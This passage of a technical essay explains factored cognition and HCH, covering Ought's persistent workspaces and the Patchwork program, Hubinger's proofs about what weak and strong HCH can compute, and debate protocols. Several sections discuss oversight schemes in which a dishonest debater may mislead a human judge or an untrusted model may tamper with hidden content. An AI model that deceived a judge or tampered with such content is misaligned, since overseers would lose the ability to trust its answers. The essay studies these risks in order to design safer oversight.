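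Suppose, as an invented example, that trees start to go wrong unnoticed at around 1,000 workspaces. An inspection that takes 200 workspaces is then reliable and can help the larger tree, but one that takes 5,000 is in the range where trees go wrong and would need its own inspection. If each H in an inspection opens one workspace, inspecting every workspace takes a tree at least as large as the original. A smaller inspection has to be selective, for example by following one suspicious answer down the tree, so it can miss a mismatch between two branches that each look fine. Ought describes this as a possible bootstrapping problem, since a system may need reflection to become good enough to carry out reflection.

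### Choosing and paying for the next step

In the simplest fixed tree, where H waits for each answer, exactly one workspace needs an action at any moment. When workspaces persist, any of them could be next, and H can't choose because she sees only one of them, so Ought needs an algorithm to choose. Ought says that looping over all the workspaces may be good enough in theory, if the aim is only to reach good answers eventually, but that in practice the choice could have a big effect on efficiency.

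In the multiplication example, getting from the correction in B1 to the correct reply in A takes seven visits if the system follows the stale marks, and 31 if it keeps going through the eight workspaces in the order of the first table. But the marks don't help find a mistake in the first place. B1 looked finished until somebody happened to reopen it. A scheduler therefore has to divide people's time between workspaces affected by a change and workspaces that might be wrong, with no obvious way to tell which of the second group to check.

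The order in which stale workspaces are updated also matters. If B and C both need corrections, an H who updates A after the first correction will have to update it again after the second. Waiting for both saves work but leaves A wrong for longer, which is bad if somebody wants to read the answer now.

In December 2018 Ought wrote that the most natural way to schedule workspaces in the long run is to ask the question-answering system itself, with questions such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?" It saw this as one example of the system reasoning about its own work, and expected such reasoning to be critical to both the promise and the challenge of factored cognition. Answering a scheduling question also takes workspaces, which have to be scheduled too, so at some level a simple fixed rule has to make the choice.

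Budgets are also harder to define when workspaces persist. In a fixed tree, a helper returns her unused budget with her reply, but a persistent workspace has no final reply. Ought's best guess is to give each new workspace a small share of its parent's budget and increase it later if necessary. An increase would mark the workspace as stale so that an H can decide how to use the extra budget, and a workspace could return any budget it doesn't need. Ought said it wasn't confident in this choice.

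This leaves it unclear whose budget a correction should come from. Fixing B1 takes one visit there and six more elsewhere. If B has already used its share, the correction stops at B until an H at A increases the budget. But A isn't stale yet, so nothing prompts anybody to open it. Meanwhile the tree contains a correct 3 × 5019 and a wrong 351 × 5019. A reserve for corrections would help, though H would have to guess its size before she knew how many mistakes there were.

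### Tracing an error to its source

Stale marks carry a known correction upwards. Often, though, only the final answer is known to be wrong, and the problem is to find which of thousands of small steps caused it. Machine learning calls this credit assignment. In a neural network, gradient descent handles it by calculating how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusting all of them slightly. Wei Dai and others discussed what could replace it in meta-execution in the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*

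The first suggestion there was to run several versions of a question in parallel, with different approaches or random choices, and compare them. Wei Dai replied that this doesn't help if every H shares the same misconception, such as one common to linguists in general. The participant who suggested it agreed, and proposed tracing the error instead. If one word in a translation is wrong, one could find the agent who produced it, check which of its inputs was wrong, and trace that input back to its own source. People might have to design the questions to make this tracing easier, just as programmers can write programs that are easier to debug.

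This way of finding the fault works in the multiplication example because every reply is either right or wrong, and an H can check each one separately. B's reply is wrong and B2 multiplied correctly, so the fault must be in B1. Wei Dai's counterexample was the translation of an ambiguous sentence, where the system has to choose one meaning. One large subtree estimates how likely the first meaning is, and another does the same for the second. If the system picks the wrong meaning, it may be that no single reply was false. Several estimates may each have been slightly off, or the evidence may have favoured the wrong meaning.

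The participant also tried a version with a database of facts that every H can consult. For example, an H looks up a vase and finds nothing, so the system doesn't know that vases can break, and the vase breaks. The system then works out that an entry saying that vases are breakable would have led to a better decision, and adds it. The next time an H looks up a vase, it finds the entry and the system handles the vase more carefully. The repair is easy once somebody knows which fact was missing, but it remained unsettled whether the system could work that out in a reasonable time when each H understands only a fragment of the original decision.

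Christiano preferred to add the failure to a store of experience. He was wary of searching for whichever tree gives the best results, because that brings back all the usual problems of machine learning. But he accepted that some trial and error is unavoidable. For example, if someone can see only the inputs and outputs of a random 20-gate circuit, at some point they can only guess and check.

Ought needs something similar to evaluate and pay workers of differing ability. In its taxonomy, it suggests occasionally asking the system "What should the reward for contribution #1 be?" and learning to predict the results of these laborious evaluations from signals that are easier to obtain. But answering that question well requires knowing what difference the contribution made, and for a step deep in a large tree this is the credit assignment problem again.

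### Why Ought planned for edits

Ought's plan, *Networks of Workspaces*, includes edits and persistence from the first stage, although Christiano had argued that nothing in the tree should ever change. Ought says it included them because it had found it challenging to answer questions recursively without persistence, and because it wanted to reduce how much depends on each H. Christiano assumed digital agents, while Ought was building for people, who misread questions and get tired.

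Persistent workspaces also suit a system that talks to a user, which would otherwise have to start a new run at every message. With them, Ought can treat each message as another edit, mark only the steps that depend on it as stale, and reuse roughly everything else.

Ought found that follow-up questions conflict with edits, because the two can fill similar roles and updating everything that depends on a dialogue seemed a hassle.

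The plan departs from Christiano's argument less than it might seem, because his concern was about changes that harm somebody H can't see. Under persistence, an edit affects other workspaces only through the questions and replies that connect them, and the stale mark shows the change to an H who can decide how to respond. The instructions for H do become vaguer, though. "Improve this" is a less clear request than "give the most helpful reply", and two Hs who disagree about what counts as an improvement could keep undoing each other's changes. Edits to free text are also harder to automate than fixed commands, a problem Ought was inclined to ignore until it had a system that worked well for people.

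Christiano was on Ought's board in May 2018, so the disagreement was probably more about what to build first than about the ideal design. Ought also kept the immutable option open. Patchwork has no true edits, but its notes propose a way to imitate them. An H who realises she asked the wrong question asks a better one and attaches a pointer to the earlier computation, so her helpers can reuse parts of it. Ought thought this would need some work to be as convenient as editing, particularly in the common cases of asking again with a larger budget or about a slightly different object. Ought meant to reconsider allowing real edits if immutable workspaces couldn't imitate them well.

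## Proofs about what pointers add to the tree's reach

So far the case for pointers has rested on examples such as the million-element list. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger analyzed mathematically which problems a tree could solve if training worked perfectly, and got different answers for trees with and without pointers.

### Classes of problems

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. Its standard model of a computer is the Turing machine, which has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed list of rules. At each step, the rules determine what the head writes, which way it moves and the machine's next state, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. With enough time and tape, a Turing machine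 can compute anything an ordinary computer can.

| Class | What it contains, for an input of n symbols |
|---|---|
| P | problems a machine can decide in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n, such as n³ |
| PSPACE | problems a machine can decide with a polynomial number of tape cells, however long it takes |
| EXP | problems a machine can decide in exponential time, such as 2<sup>n</sup> steps |
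| R | all problems that some program can decide and always halt |

Each class includes the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P and that R is larger than EXP. Most believe that PSPACE lies strictly between P and EXP, but nobody has proved it. On an input of 300 symbols, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes in 27 million, while one that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps needs more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

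Hubinger assumes that H can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing beyond it. During training, H can ask the model questions, which takes her only the time needed to write each question and read the answer. Hubinger sets no limit on the model's power and assumes that training makes it optimal. In the version closest to HCH, the model M learns to imitate an H who can consult M. An optimal M answers every question q exactly as H would with M's help, so M(q) = H(q, M).

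He then says that a training method "accesses" a class if, for every problem in it, H has a polynomial-time strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. H only has to know that the model is optimal, and doesn't have to be able to check its answers.

### Weak HCH and exponential time

Hubinger first showed that weak HCH reaches PSPACE. H receives a question that describes a Turing machine's state, the symbol under its head, and the tape on either side. She carries out one step and sends the new description to M as another question, so each H consults only one other. When some H sees the machine halt, she replies "accept" or "reject", and everyone above her passes the reply on. This works as long as the tape is short enough for H to copy.

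A relay of this kind can't do better. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved that a language model system that keeps all its work in one context of limited size can solve only problems whose memory needs fit in a context of that size, however cleverly it summarises and discards old text.

In July 2020, with some help from Sam Eisenstat, Hubinger raised the result for weak HCH to EXP. The new strategy never copies the tape. H refers to steps and cells by number, and asks about one cell at a time. If p is the problem, there are three kinds of question:

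| Question | Reply | How H finds it |
|---|---|---|
| p | accept or reject | works out a number of steps by which the machine must have halted, and asks what state it is in then |
| p:i | the state and the symbol under the head after i steps | asks for the same information at step i − 1, along with the symbols to the left and right of the head, and applies the machine's rule |
| p:i:j | the symbol j cells from the head after i steps | asks for the state and symbol at step i − 1, works out how the head moved, and asks what was in the same cell at that step |

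H can answer questions about step 0 without a helper. Hubinger starts the machine on a blank tape, but if the tape holds the input instead, H can copy the symbol from p.

Every question contains the problem and at most two numbers, which stay short. A machine that runs for 2<sup>300</sup> steps may use far more tape than anyone could write down, but the number of its last step has only 91 digits. The head moves at most one cell per step, so the cell numbers also have at most 91 digits.

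A small machine that adds one to a binary number shows how much work this takes. It starts at the last digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and halts. Starting from 1011 (eleven), the tape changes to 1010, then 1000, then 1100 (twelve).

Weak HCH needs 24 questions, counting the one at the top, to find the machine's state after those three steps. Only 13 are different, because several Hs ask about the same cell at the same moment. With T steps there are at most (T + 1)² different questions, but without caching the total number of questions roughly doubles, or worse, with each extra step. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own version of the proof and add that the chain of nested questions can be exponentially long.

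The example also shows a minor error in Hubinger's published strategy. In the first step, the machine changes the last digit from 1 to 0. If a later H asks about that cell, the strategy has her helper return 1, the symbol from before the step, so the change is lost. This is easy to fix, because the helper knows the rule and can return the symbol the machine wrote.

Hubinger proved only a lower bound on what weak HCH can do. Yang and colleagues also give an upper bound for recursive systems. If each call stores at most L symbols, an ordinary computer can do the same work in time exponential in L, because there are only exponentially many different questions of that length and the computer can fill in a table of their answers. Weak HCH with a polynomial-time H appears to fit this description as long as every chain of questions ends. If so, it can solve exactly the problems in EXP.

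### Strong HCH and R

Hubinger's proof for strong HCH reuses the relay but puts the tape behind pointers. He represents the tape on each side of the head as a doubly linked list, in which every item points to both of its neighbours. This doesn't fit well with messages that never change, because whichever of two neighbouring items H wrote first couldn't include a pointer to the other. Two one-way lists that start at the head and lead outwards work just as well.

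For the adding machine, the starting tape and the new messages look like this, with names kept fixed for readability:

| Pointer | Contents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| #1 | 1, then #2 | starting tape |
| #2 | 0, then #3 | starting tape |
| #3 | 1, then #4 | starting tape |
| #4 | nothing further | starting tape |
| #5 | 0, then #4 | written by H1 |
| #6 | 0, then #5 | written by H2 |

The head starts on the last 1 of 1011. The digits to its left, read outwards from the head, are 1, 0, 1, and there is nothing to its right.

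| Who | Question she receives | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | adding; left #1; here 1; right #4 | writes #5, unlocks #1, and asks "adding; left #2; here 1; right #5" |
| H2 | adding; left #2; here 1; right #5 | writes #6, unlocks #2, and asks "adding; left #3; here 0; right #6" |
| H3 | adding; left #3; here 0; right #6 | replies "halted; left #3; here 1; right #6" |

H1 and H2 pass the reply up unchanged. Someone who opens every pointer in it finds a 1 to the left, a 1 under the head and two 0s to the right, which makes 1100. H1 and H2 each unlock one pointer and write one short message, and H3 doesn't unlock anything. If the number had a million more digits on the left, they would do the same work. Hubinger notes that the step itself takes a fixed amount of time, so H spends most of her effort copying the problem p into the next question.

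The general proof is by induction on the number of steps the machine has left. If the machine is about to halt, H can see the answer herself. If the tree answers correctly whenever k steps remain, it also answers correctly when k + 1 remain, because H carries out one step and passes on the resulting state, which has k steps left. Every problem in R can be solved by a machine that always halts, so strong HCH can solve it too.

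The proof depends on the machine halting. If it runs forever, each H only passes on the reply from the H after her. An M that replied "accept" to every question along the way would still be optimal, and so would one that always replied "reject". The forum user cousin_it had suspected more generally that HCH might have many self-consistent solutions, including one in which a "universal answer" brainwashes H into repeating it. Christiano, in the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined when the chains of questions don't end. He said that if a bad solution exists, it takes work to rule it out.

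### Short names for long things

Weak HCH can already refer to something without showing it, by using a description such as "the symbol five cells left of the head after step 900" as a name. But these names get longer as the computation does. Suppose a machine with an input of 100 symbols runs for 2 to the power of 2<sup>100</sup> steps. The number of its last step has more than 10<sup>29</sup> digits, and no H could write it. Pointers add only local names to the proof, such as #2, which stay short even when the full address would be too long to write out.

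The gap between EXP and R has no practical importance in itself, because nobody can wait for a computation that takes more than exponential time. Sorting a list, the task that showed why Ought's tree needed pointers, is in P, so Hubinger's H can read and sort a million elements herself. His proofs therefore can't show what pointers do for an H who has only 15 minutes.

Ought has an informal argument, which fits this H better, that a tree or a relay with pointers is computationally universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation. H only has to perform one step of a universal Turing machine, a single machine that can run any program written on its tape, and she needs to see only the current cell. Ought also proposes building an interpreter for Scheme, a small programming language, by following a standard textbook. It expected this to be straightforward for the part of the language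 without definitions and assignments. Neither approach is written out as a proof, though Ought later tested Affable on the lambda calculus, the formal system on which Scheme is based.

With a fixed H, pointers make a much bigger difference than the step from EXP to R, because without them an input longer than she can read can't enter the tree. With pointers, each H in the adding example needs only a state, one symbol and two short names, however long the tape is. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit on input length in their theorems, which assume a context at least as long as the input. Recursion doesn't shorten the input a call has to read, so a model still can't find one fact in a very long text without some other way to retrieve it.

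*Position* (2026) reviews similar universality claims about language models and finds that a fixed model with a fixed context can be universal, but only when the surrounding system manages the context correctly. One of the works it reviews, Schuurmans (2023), tested a real language model with outside memory. The model could simulate every kind of single step in a universal language, but Schuurmans didn't prove how a model of this type carries them out.

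*Neural Paging* (2026) offers a theorem for a model that keeps the tape in outside memory as blocks, each tagged with its address. The theorem's memory condition looks too weak, because it only requires memory to grow with the input, when it has to grow as fast as the tape. Longer tapes also need longer addresses, so a fixed context would eventually be too short to hold one. Local names like #2 avoid this problem.

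### What the proofs say about people

The proofs assume a model that is optimal at every step, which nobody expects to train. Experiments by Yang and colleagues give some idea of how far a real model is from this. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model to solve logic puzzles by recursive search, in which the model passes each smaller puzzle to a fresh copy of itself. It got 98% of the easy puzzles right and 95% of the medium ones, but only 64% of the hard ones, which were larger than any it had trained on. Guessing would give 50%. The much larger models in the comparison scored between 46% and 53% on the hard puzzles, but the comparison favours the recursive model because the others had no training on this procedure.

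The team also trained a small model from scratch to judge positions in Go on a 4 × 4 board, and checked whether it reproduced the whole search without a mistake. It did so for 91.8% of searches like those in training and 38.5% of longer ones. Two models with the same training but without recursion reproduced 1.0% and 5.6% of the longer searches. Recursion helped, but most of the longer searches still contained errors, even on this small board.

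In the comments on Hubinger's post about these results, one reader argued that physical machines can't solve problems outside P, whereas HCH and similar proposals would solve such problems if training were perfect. No real machine could then match the perfectly trained system, and the existing safety arguments for these proposals are all about that system. Hubinger agreed with the gist but didn't think it was necessarily bad news. It means researchers need guarantees that hold for imperfect models too.

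Rohin Shah, reviewing the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, objected to taking the complexity classes literally. He can solve any SAT problem (the very hard type in Yang's puzzles) with fewer than ten clauses, but he can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that is in P. As he put it, "Complexity classes impose scaling limits; humans have resource limits". Another commenter added that a problem can be in P even if nobody has found a fast algorithm for it.

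Shah read the proofs as analogies that show how a proposal might let people do more than they could alone. He compared them to proofs that a learning algorithm would eventually find the best policy under ideal conditions, which give him more confidence in the algorithm even though the conditions never hold. Hubinger said he had assumed what he needed for the proofs to work, and that calling them something like analogies was reasonable.

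But Shah found these analogies weaker than the one for debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In debate's PSPACE proof, the debaters narrow their disagreement, which is also the reason to expect debate to reward honesty in practice. In Hubinger's proofs, people imitate a Turing machine, and Shah didn't expect any of the proposals to work that way. This seems to me the strongest objection, since it would hold even if training were perfect.

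cousin_it asked Christiano to imagine a tree of people with 10 levels, in which each person has one day and can make 10 queries to the next level. Christiano guessed that such a tree could do something in the ballpark of going "from no calculus to general relativity", at least if messages could contain pointers. He added that this depends on the person and is hard to know, and that most people aren't so optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what people at each level would do all day. Christiano didn't answer in that thread.

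That tree contains 1,111,111,111 people, who work for about 3 million years between them. To run a Turing machine for a billion steps, the person at the top could split the run into ten consecutive parts and give one to each helper, who would reply with a pointer to the situation the machine had reached. If each person at the bottom did one step, the tree would get through a billion steps. If they each did a step every ten seconds for eight hours, the total would be about 2.9 trillion, which a computer running a billion steps a second finishes in 48 minutes.

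If Christiano's guess is anywhere near right, it must be because of what a person can understand in a day, which the universality argument ignores. Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop debate, has a similar concern about the human steps. He thinks of debate and amplification as faster ways to evaluate a huge computation made of human judgements. If people are systematically biased, that computation may be unsafe before any training begins.

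### Pointers that nobody can alter

Hubinger's proof also needs pointers that nobody can tamper with. In the adding example, suppose something changes the 0 behind #5 to a 1 after H1 has written it. H3 gives the same reply as before, but the number behind it is now 1101, or thirteen. No H unlocks #5 during the run, so nobody notices. Software that never overwrites a message prevents this. Tampering is harder to prevent when an untrusted model supplies the hidden contents, as in debate.

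In one version of debate, based on an idea of Christiano's, the debaters can commit to a table of unlimited size and then show the judge pointers to single cells. For a Turing machine, the table has a row for each step and a column for each tape cell. A cell's full address may be too long for the judge to read, so the judge must be able to verify a move from one cell to its neighbour. The judge can then check a cell by looking at only a few cells in the row above, as in weak HCH, but with pointers in place of row and column numbers.

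This reaches RE, though no real computer has unlimited memory. RE contains all of R, plus problems where a program can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". One reader worried that a dishonest debater could keep the judge busy forever. Irving replied that only the debaters do unlimited work, while a fixed polynomial bounds the judge's work, and that a dishonest debater can't force an honest one to do much more work than an honest case would need.

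A cryptographic commitment scheme is a practical relative of the tamper-proof pointer. It lets a model publish a short string that binds it to a long object, and later open chosen parts of the object in a way that others can check. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses such a scheme to verify a single model's work without an opponent. The model commits to two polynomials, one encoding every question the computation sends to an outside source and the other encoding the answers. The verifier has the model open both at one random point and checks that the answer there matches the question. Different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a false set of answers almost certainly fails the check.

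This requires the outside source to behave like a low-degree polynomial, and there is no obvious reason to expect that of human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* explains that earlier single-model proofs fail precisely when a computation can consult human judgement or the web. It also gives a protocol for ordinary sources, but only for computations that still give the right result when a small fraction of the source's answers are wrong.

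Other recent theory keeps the addresses short enough to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits a judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate, or simple logical operation, in a circuit. Her opponent, Bob, then gives the number of one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the gate number takes 20 bits and the three values take one bit each, for a total of 23. Bob's number works as an ordinary written pointer, and the judge can rely on it because Bob wants to find a real mistake. But the count leaves out the work of writing a million values, and checking a gate is trivial, unlike many steps of human reasoning.

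The debaters in that result have unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives them limited power and treats human judgement as an outside source that the protocol should consult as rarely as possible, but it requires the computation to be stable. Roughly, this means that small changes in the answers to sub-questions don't change the final answer much. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies this requirement further. When people simulate a Turing machine one step at a time, one wrong cell can change the final answer. That kind of computation seems unstable, so this theory probably doesn't cover the computations in Hubinger's proofs.

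## Patchwork, a working system with lazy pointers

The proofs about pointers assume that messages never change, that pointers lead to the right content, and that answers eventually arrive. Anyone who builds the system has to write code to make these assumptions hold, and decide what happens when an answer doesn't arrive. Ben Weinstein-Raun did this in 2018 with Patchwork, a small open-source Python program that Ought describes as a test bed for HCH.

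Patchwork runs on the command line. The user types a question, and the program shows her one context at a time and waits for one action in each. A single user plays every H in the tree, so she may remember things that the current H shouldn't know. A successful session is therefore weak evidence about whether isolated people could do the same work. It can show whether the design is complete enough to run, and the shortcomings of Weinstein-Raun's program show which parts of the design nobody had thought through.

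Ought intended Patchwork to become the foundation of a web application with many users and a lot of automation. So Patchwork keeps the whole state of a computation in an explicit store, where in principle several people could work on it.

### A store that keeps each piece of data once

The store maps addresses, which are basically unique identifiers, to pieces of data. If someone adds data that the store already holds, the store returns the existing address and does not keep a second copy.

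Ought's example of a list shows how this works for nested data. In Patchwork a user makes something into a separate object by putting it in square brackets, so she can type the list a, b, c, d like this, with extra spaces here for readability:

`[ [a] [ [b] [ [c] [ [d] [] ] ] ] ]`

Each item holds a letter and the rest of the list, and the last item ends with an empty pair of brackets. The list takes up nine pieces of data: the four letters, the four items, and the empty end. The inner pieces have to be stored first because the outer ones contain their addresses.

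Suppose another H later types the list b, c, d. The store already has all seven of its pieces. The letters match, and the item that pairs d with the empty end contains the same two addresses as before, so it matches too. The same is true of each item outwards to the one that starts with b. The store adds nothing and returns the address of that item. To decide whether two pieces are equal, Patchwork replaces each address in them with the address of the original, then compares the text they would print as. Two lists of a million elements therefore need only a comparison of their outermost items, as long as the store has already recognised the duplicates inside them.

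The store also gives out addresses, which programmers call promises, for data that doesn't exist yet. When H asks a sub-question, she immediately gets a pointer to its answer, before anyone has written it. The store records which data is pending and who is waiting for it. The helper's reply fulfils the promise.

When a reply matches text already in the store, Patchwork reuses the existing entry. If seven helpers all reply "yes", the store keeps the first "yes" and turns the other six promises into aliases for it. A reply of "Yes.", with a capital letter and a full stop, counts as new because Patchwork compares the exact text.

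### What H sees and what she can do

A workspace in Patchwork is a set of pointers into the store, and a context adds to it the set of pointers that are currently unlocked. On the screen, H finds four fields:

| Field | What it contains | At first |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | the workspace as it was before the latest change | locked |
| Question | the question H has to answer | unlocked |
| Scratchpad | notes that an earlier H left | unlocked |
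| Sub-questions | each sub-question so far, with its answer and the workspace that produced the answer | the questions are unlocked, the answers and workspaces are locked |

A locked pointer appears as a dollar sign and a name, such as `$12`. For the first sub-question, `$q1` is the question, `$a1` is the answer and `$w1` is the workspace used to answer it. An unlocked pointer appears in square brackets with its contents, as in `[$1: Hello, world]`.

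H can take four actions:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| `ask` | adds a sub-question and creates a workspace for the helper who will answer it |
| `scratch` | replaces the notes in the scratchpad |
| `unlock` | gives the next H the same workspace with one more pointer open |
| `reply` | answers the question and ends the work on it |

Patchwork's actions are close to Christiano's list of operations for meta-execution, but it has no pointers to agents, so H can't send a follow-up question to somebody who has already replied. Patchwork also adds a scratchpad, which matters because each action produces a new context, and the program may show that context to somebody else, who can see only what is on the screen.

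A part of the program called the scheduler carries out H's commands at times it selects, not as soon as H types them. It updates the store and produces the new contexts. An `ask` produces two, the asker's next context and the helper's first. The scheduler also selects which context to show to which user, and when. It handles Patchwork's caching as well.

### Checking whether a list is sorted

If someone uses `ask` to pose Ought's question of whether the list a, b, c, d is sorted, the H who gets the question sees a single pointer in place of the list. The table shows a sensible way to proceed, with the pointers numbered in the order they appear. This assumes that a pointer, once opened, stays open on later screens.

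| Screen | Question field | Sub-questions | H's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `is the list $1 sorted?` | none | `unlock $1` |
| 2 | `is the list [$1: $2 $3] sorted?` | none | `unlock $3` |
| 3 | `is the list [$1: $2 [$3: $4 $5]] sorted?` | none | `ask is $2 before $4 in the alphabet?` |
| 4 | same as screen 3 | the first, with its answer locked | `ask is the list $3 sorted?` |
| 5 | same as screen 3 | both, with their answers locked | `unlock $a1` |
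| 6 | same as screen 3 | both, with "yes" visible for the first | `unlock $a2` |
| 7 | same as screen 3 | both, with "yes" visible for each | `reply yes` |

On screen 6, all four fields together look roughly like this:

```
Predecessor:    (locked)
Question:       is the list [$1: $2 [$3: $4 $5]] sorted?
Scratchpad:     (empty)
Sub-questions:
  1. [$q1: is $2 before $4 in the alphabet?]
     answer [$a1: yes]      workspace $w1
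  2. [$q2: is the list $3 sorted?]
     answer $a2             workspace $w2
```

The top-level H never sees a letter. Her first helper gets the question `is $1 before $2 in the alphabet?`, opens both pointers, finds a and b, and replies "yes". Her second helper gets the list b, c, d and does what the top-level H did. At the bottom of the tree, an H opens a list that contains only d, finds nothing after it, and replies "yes". The whole run takes seven workspaces and 33 actions, and without caching the single user has to type every action.

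H cannot tell from Screen 2 whether the pointers in `$2 $3` are the two elements of a short list or the first element and the rest of a longer one. If she takes them for two elements, she will ask whether `$2` is before `$3`, and her helper will open `$3` and find two more pointers instead of a letter. Christiano's messages avoid this by describing the structure in words, as in "the list with first element #2 and remaining elements #3". Patchwork also allows any text between pointers, but Ought's example leaves it out, so every H has to know the convention already.

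### Three questions in a row

On screen 4 of the sorting example, H asks her second question before she has read the answer to the first. Patchwork goes further, because an unread answer can be part of the next question. Ought's instructions describe three questions, where the answer to the first goes into the second and the answer to the second goes into the third.

Multiplying 301 by 5019 fits this pattern. H asks H1 for 3 × 5019, H2 for that product times 100, and H3 for H2's result plus 5019. Each helper sees the pointer in her question as `$1`.

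| Who | What she sees | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | `what is 301 * 5019?` | `ask what is 3 * 5019?` | H gets `$a1`, which is still unwritten |
| H | one sub-question | `ask what is $a1 * 100?` | H gets `$a2`, also unwritten |
| H | two sub-questions | `ask what is $a2 + 5019?` | H gets `$a3`, also unwritten |
| H | three sub-questions | `unlock $a3` | H's next context waits |
| H3 | `what is $1 + 5019?` | `unlock $1` | H3's next context waits |
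| H2 | `what is $1 * 100?` | `unlock $1` | H2's next context waits |
| H1 | `what is 3 * 5019?` | `reply 15057` | H2 can continue |
| H2 | `what is [$1: 15057] * 100?` | `reply 1505700` | H3 can continue |
| H3 | `what is [$1: 1505700] + 5019?` | `reply 1510719` | H can continue |
| H | `[$a3: 1510719]` | `reply 1510719` | the question has its answer |

This takes ten actions. If H had opened each answer before asking the next question and typed the numbers into her questions, the total would also have been ten, with seven by her and one by each of her three helpers. Using lazy pointers doesn't finish the work sooner either, because the three steps depend on one another. But H waits only once, and she never sees 15,057 or 1,505,700. Her first four screens would have been the same whatever those numbers were.

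H could even skip the last unlocking and type `reply $a3`. She wouldn't wait at all, and whoever asked her would get a pointer to an answer that might not exist yet. The first person who needs to know the number would wait for it instead.

This kind of waiting shouldn't lead to a deadlock, in which two helpers each wait for the other, because questions never change after H asks them. The second question can contain `$a1`, but the first can't contain `$a2`, since that pointer didn't exist when H wrote it. If H could edit the first question, she could accidentally make the two questions depend on each other.

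### Which kind of lazy

Ought lists lazy evaluation among Patchwork's features, but the instructions to users describe only when H has to wait. If she unlocks a pointer, the system doesn't show her the next context until at least that result is ready. She can pass a locked pointer around without waiting.

This leaves open what happens to a question whose answer nobody opens. Take the list d, a, b, c. H takes the same first five actions as before, finds that `$a1` is "no" because d does not come before a, and replies "no" on screen 6. She never opens `$a2`, the answer to whether a, b, c is sorted. The two possible schedulers would then do very different amounts of work:

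| Scheduler | Actions on the top question and first comparison | Actions on the unread question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| works on a question only when somebody is waiting for its answer | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| works on every open question | 9 | up to 23 | up to 32 |

Only the first scheduler is lazy in the sense that saves labour. The second puts helpers to work before H needs their answers, so it only saves her waiting time. Both fit Ought's instructions equally well, since H would notice no difference except in how long she waits.

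There is some evidence for the first reading. Ought explains Patchwork's features using terms from its taxonomy, in which it describes lazy evaluation as a possible way to save human work. The store also records who is waiting for which piece of data, which is the information a scheduler needs to work only on demand. But Ought's description of the scheduler doesn't support this reading, because it lets the scheduler choose any context to show next and includes no rule about demand.

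The choice of scheduler matters most for endless answers, such as a list of all the primes, where the rest of the list is always the unwritten answer to another question. The first scheduler extends the list only as far as somebody reads. The second never runs out of questions to work on, so if it is poorly designed, it could use all its users' time on primes that nobody wants.

### Answers that fail after H has passed them on

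A promise can also fail because the helper has no useful answer to give. The question may make no sense, or she may run out of budget in a system with budgets (Patchwork has none). By then, H may have put the pointer to her answer into other questions. Ought's example of such a question is "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?"

In the chain of three questions, suppose that H1 can't read the first question and replies "I can't answer that question." H2 opens her pointer, finds that she is being asked to multiply that sentence by 100, and replies that she can't. H3 finds H2's reply where a number should be and also replies that she can't do it. H opens `$a3` and reads that somebody couldn't add something to 5019, so she has to open `$a2` and then `$a1` to find out why. Two of her questions and all four actions by H2 and H3 were wasted. If she had read the first answer straight away,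 she could have reworded the first question before asking the other two.

The problem arises because Patchwork locks the entire reply to a question. H can go on without reading any of it, but then she can't tell whether it is an answer or an error message. In meta-execution, only the pointers inside the reply are locked, so H would see an error message immediately.

The software can't tell them apart either, since both are just text. It can't search for "I can't answer that question", because that sentence may be a correct answer, for example when the question is what a witness told the court. Ought concluded that a system like this needs a separate way to mark an answer as failed.

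It suggested that each sub-question could lead to two possible next contexts for H, one in which the helper succeeded and one in which she failed. The system would create only the more likely one and let H continue from there. If the prediction turned out to be wrong, the system would go back, create the other context, and discard all the work that had depended on the wrong one. Ought compares this to branch prediction in computer processors. A processor often reaches an "if" in a program before the condition has been computed, so it predicts the outcome, continues, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. Work done on a prediction like this is called speculative execution.

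In the chain, H would ask her first question and continue in the context that assumes it succeeds. When H1 fails, the system would restore the context from just after the first question, with a note that the question had failed. H would then rephrase it, and the second and third questions would disappear, along with all of H2's and H3's work. She would learn about the failure at the point where she can act on it, and nobody would have to read a complaint about an earlier complaint.

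To backtrack from a failed answer, the system must know which work depended on it. A record of who is waiting for `$a1` isn't enough, because H passed the pointer on and isn't waiting for it herself. The system must also guess well, because a wrong guess could waste an hour of somebody's work, whereas a processor that guesses wrong loses only a tiny fraction of a second. If, for illustration, each answer succeeds nine times out of ten, a chain of three has a 73% chance of finishing without backtracking, and a chain of ten has only a 35% chance.

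Ought also considered guessing the form of a successful answer. If replies to a certain kind of question usually read "The answer is #1", the system could show H that sentence before the helper has written anything, with `#1` as a locked pointer that H could pass on. If the reply turned out to be "There are two answers, #1 and #2", the system would go back to the point where it guessed. It could also guess the contents of any other pointer that H wants to open.

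Speculation of this kind would remove some of the waiting that remains in Patchwork, but it would add human labour on guesses that fail, while the main attraction of lazy evaluation is that it might save labour. Ought expected speculation to be easier in a system with edits or some other way to reuse most of an abandoned computation. It also asked how guessing the form of an answer relates to distillation, in which a trained model predicts the whole answer, and whether one technology could do both. A good enough predictor would make much of the tree below a question unnecessary.

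### Reflection that misses what H read

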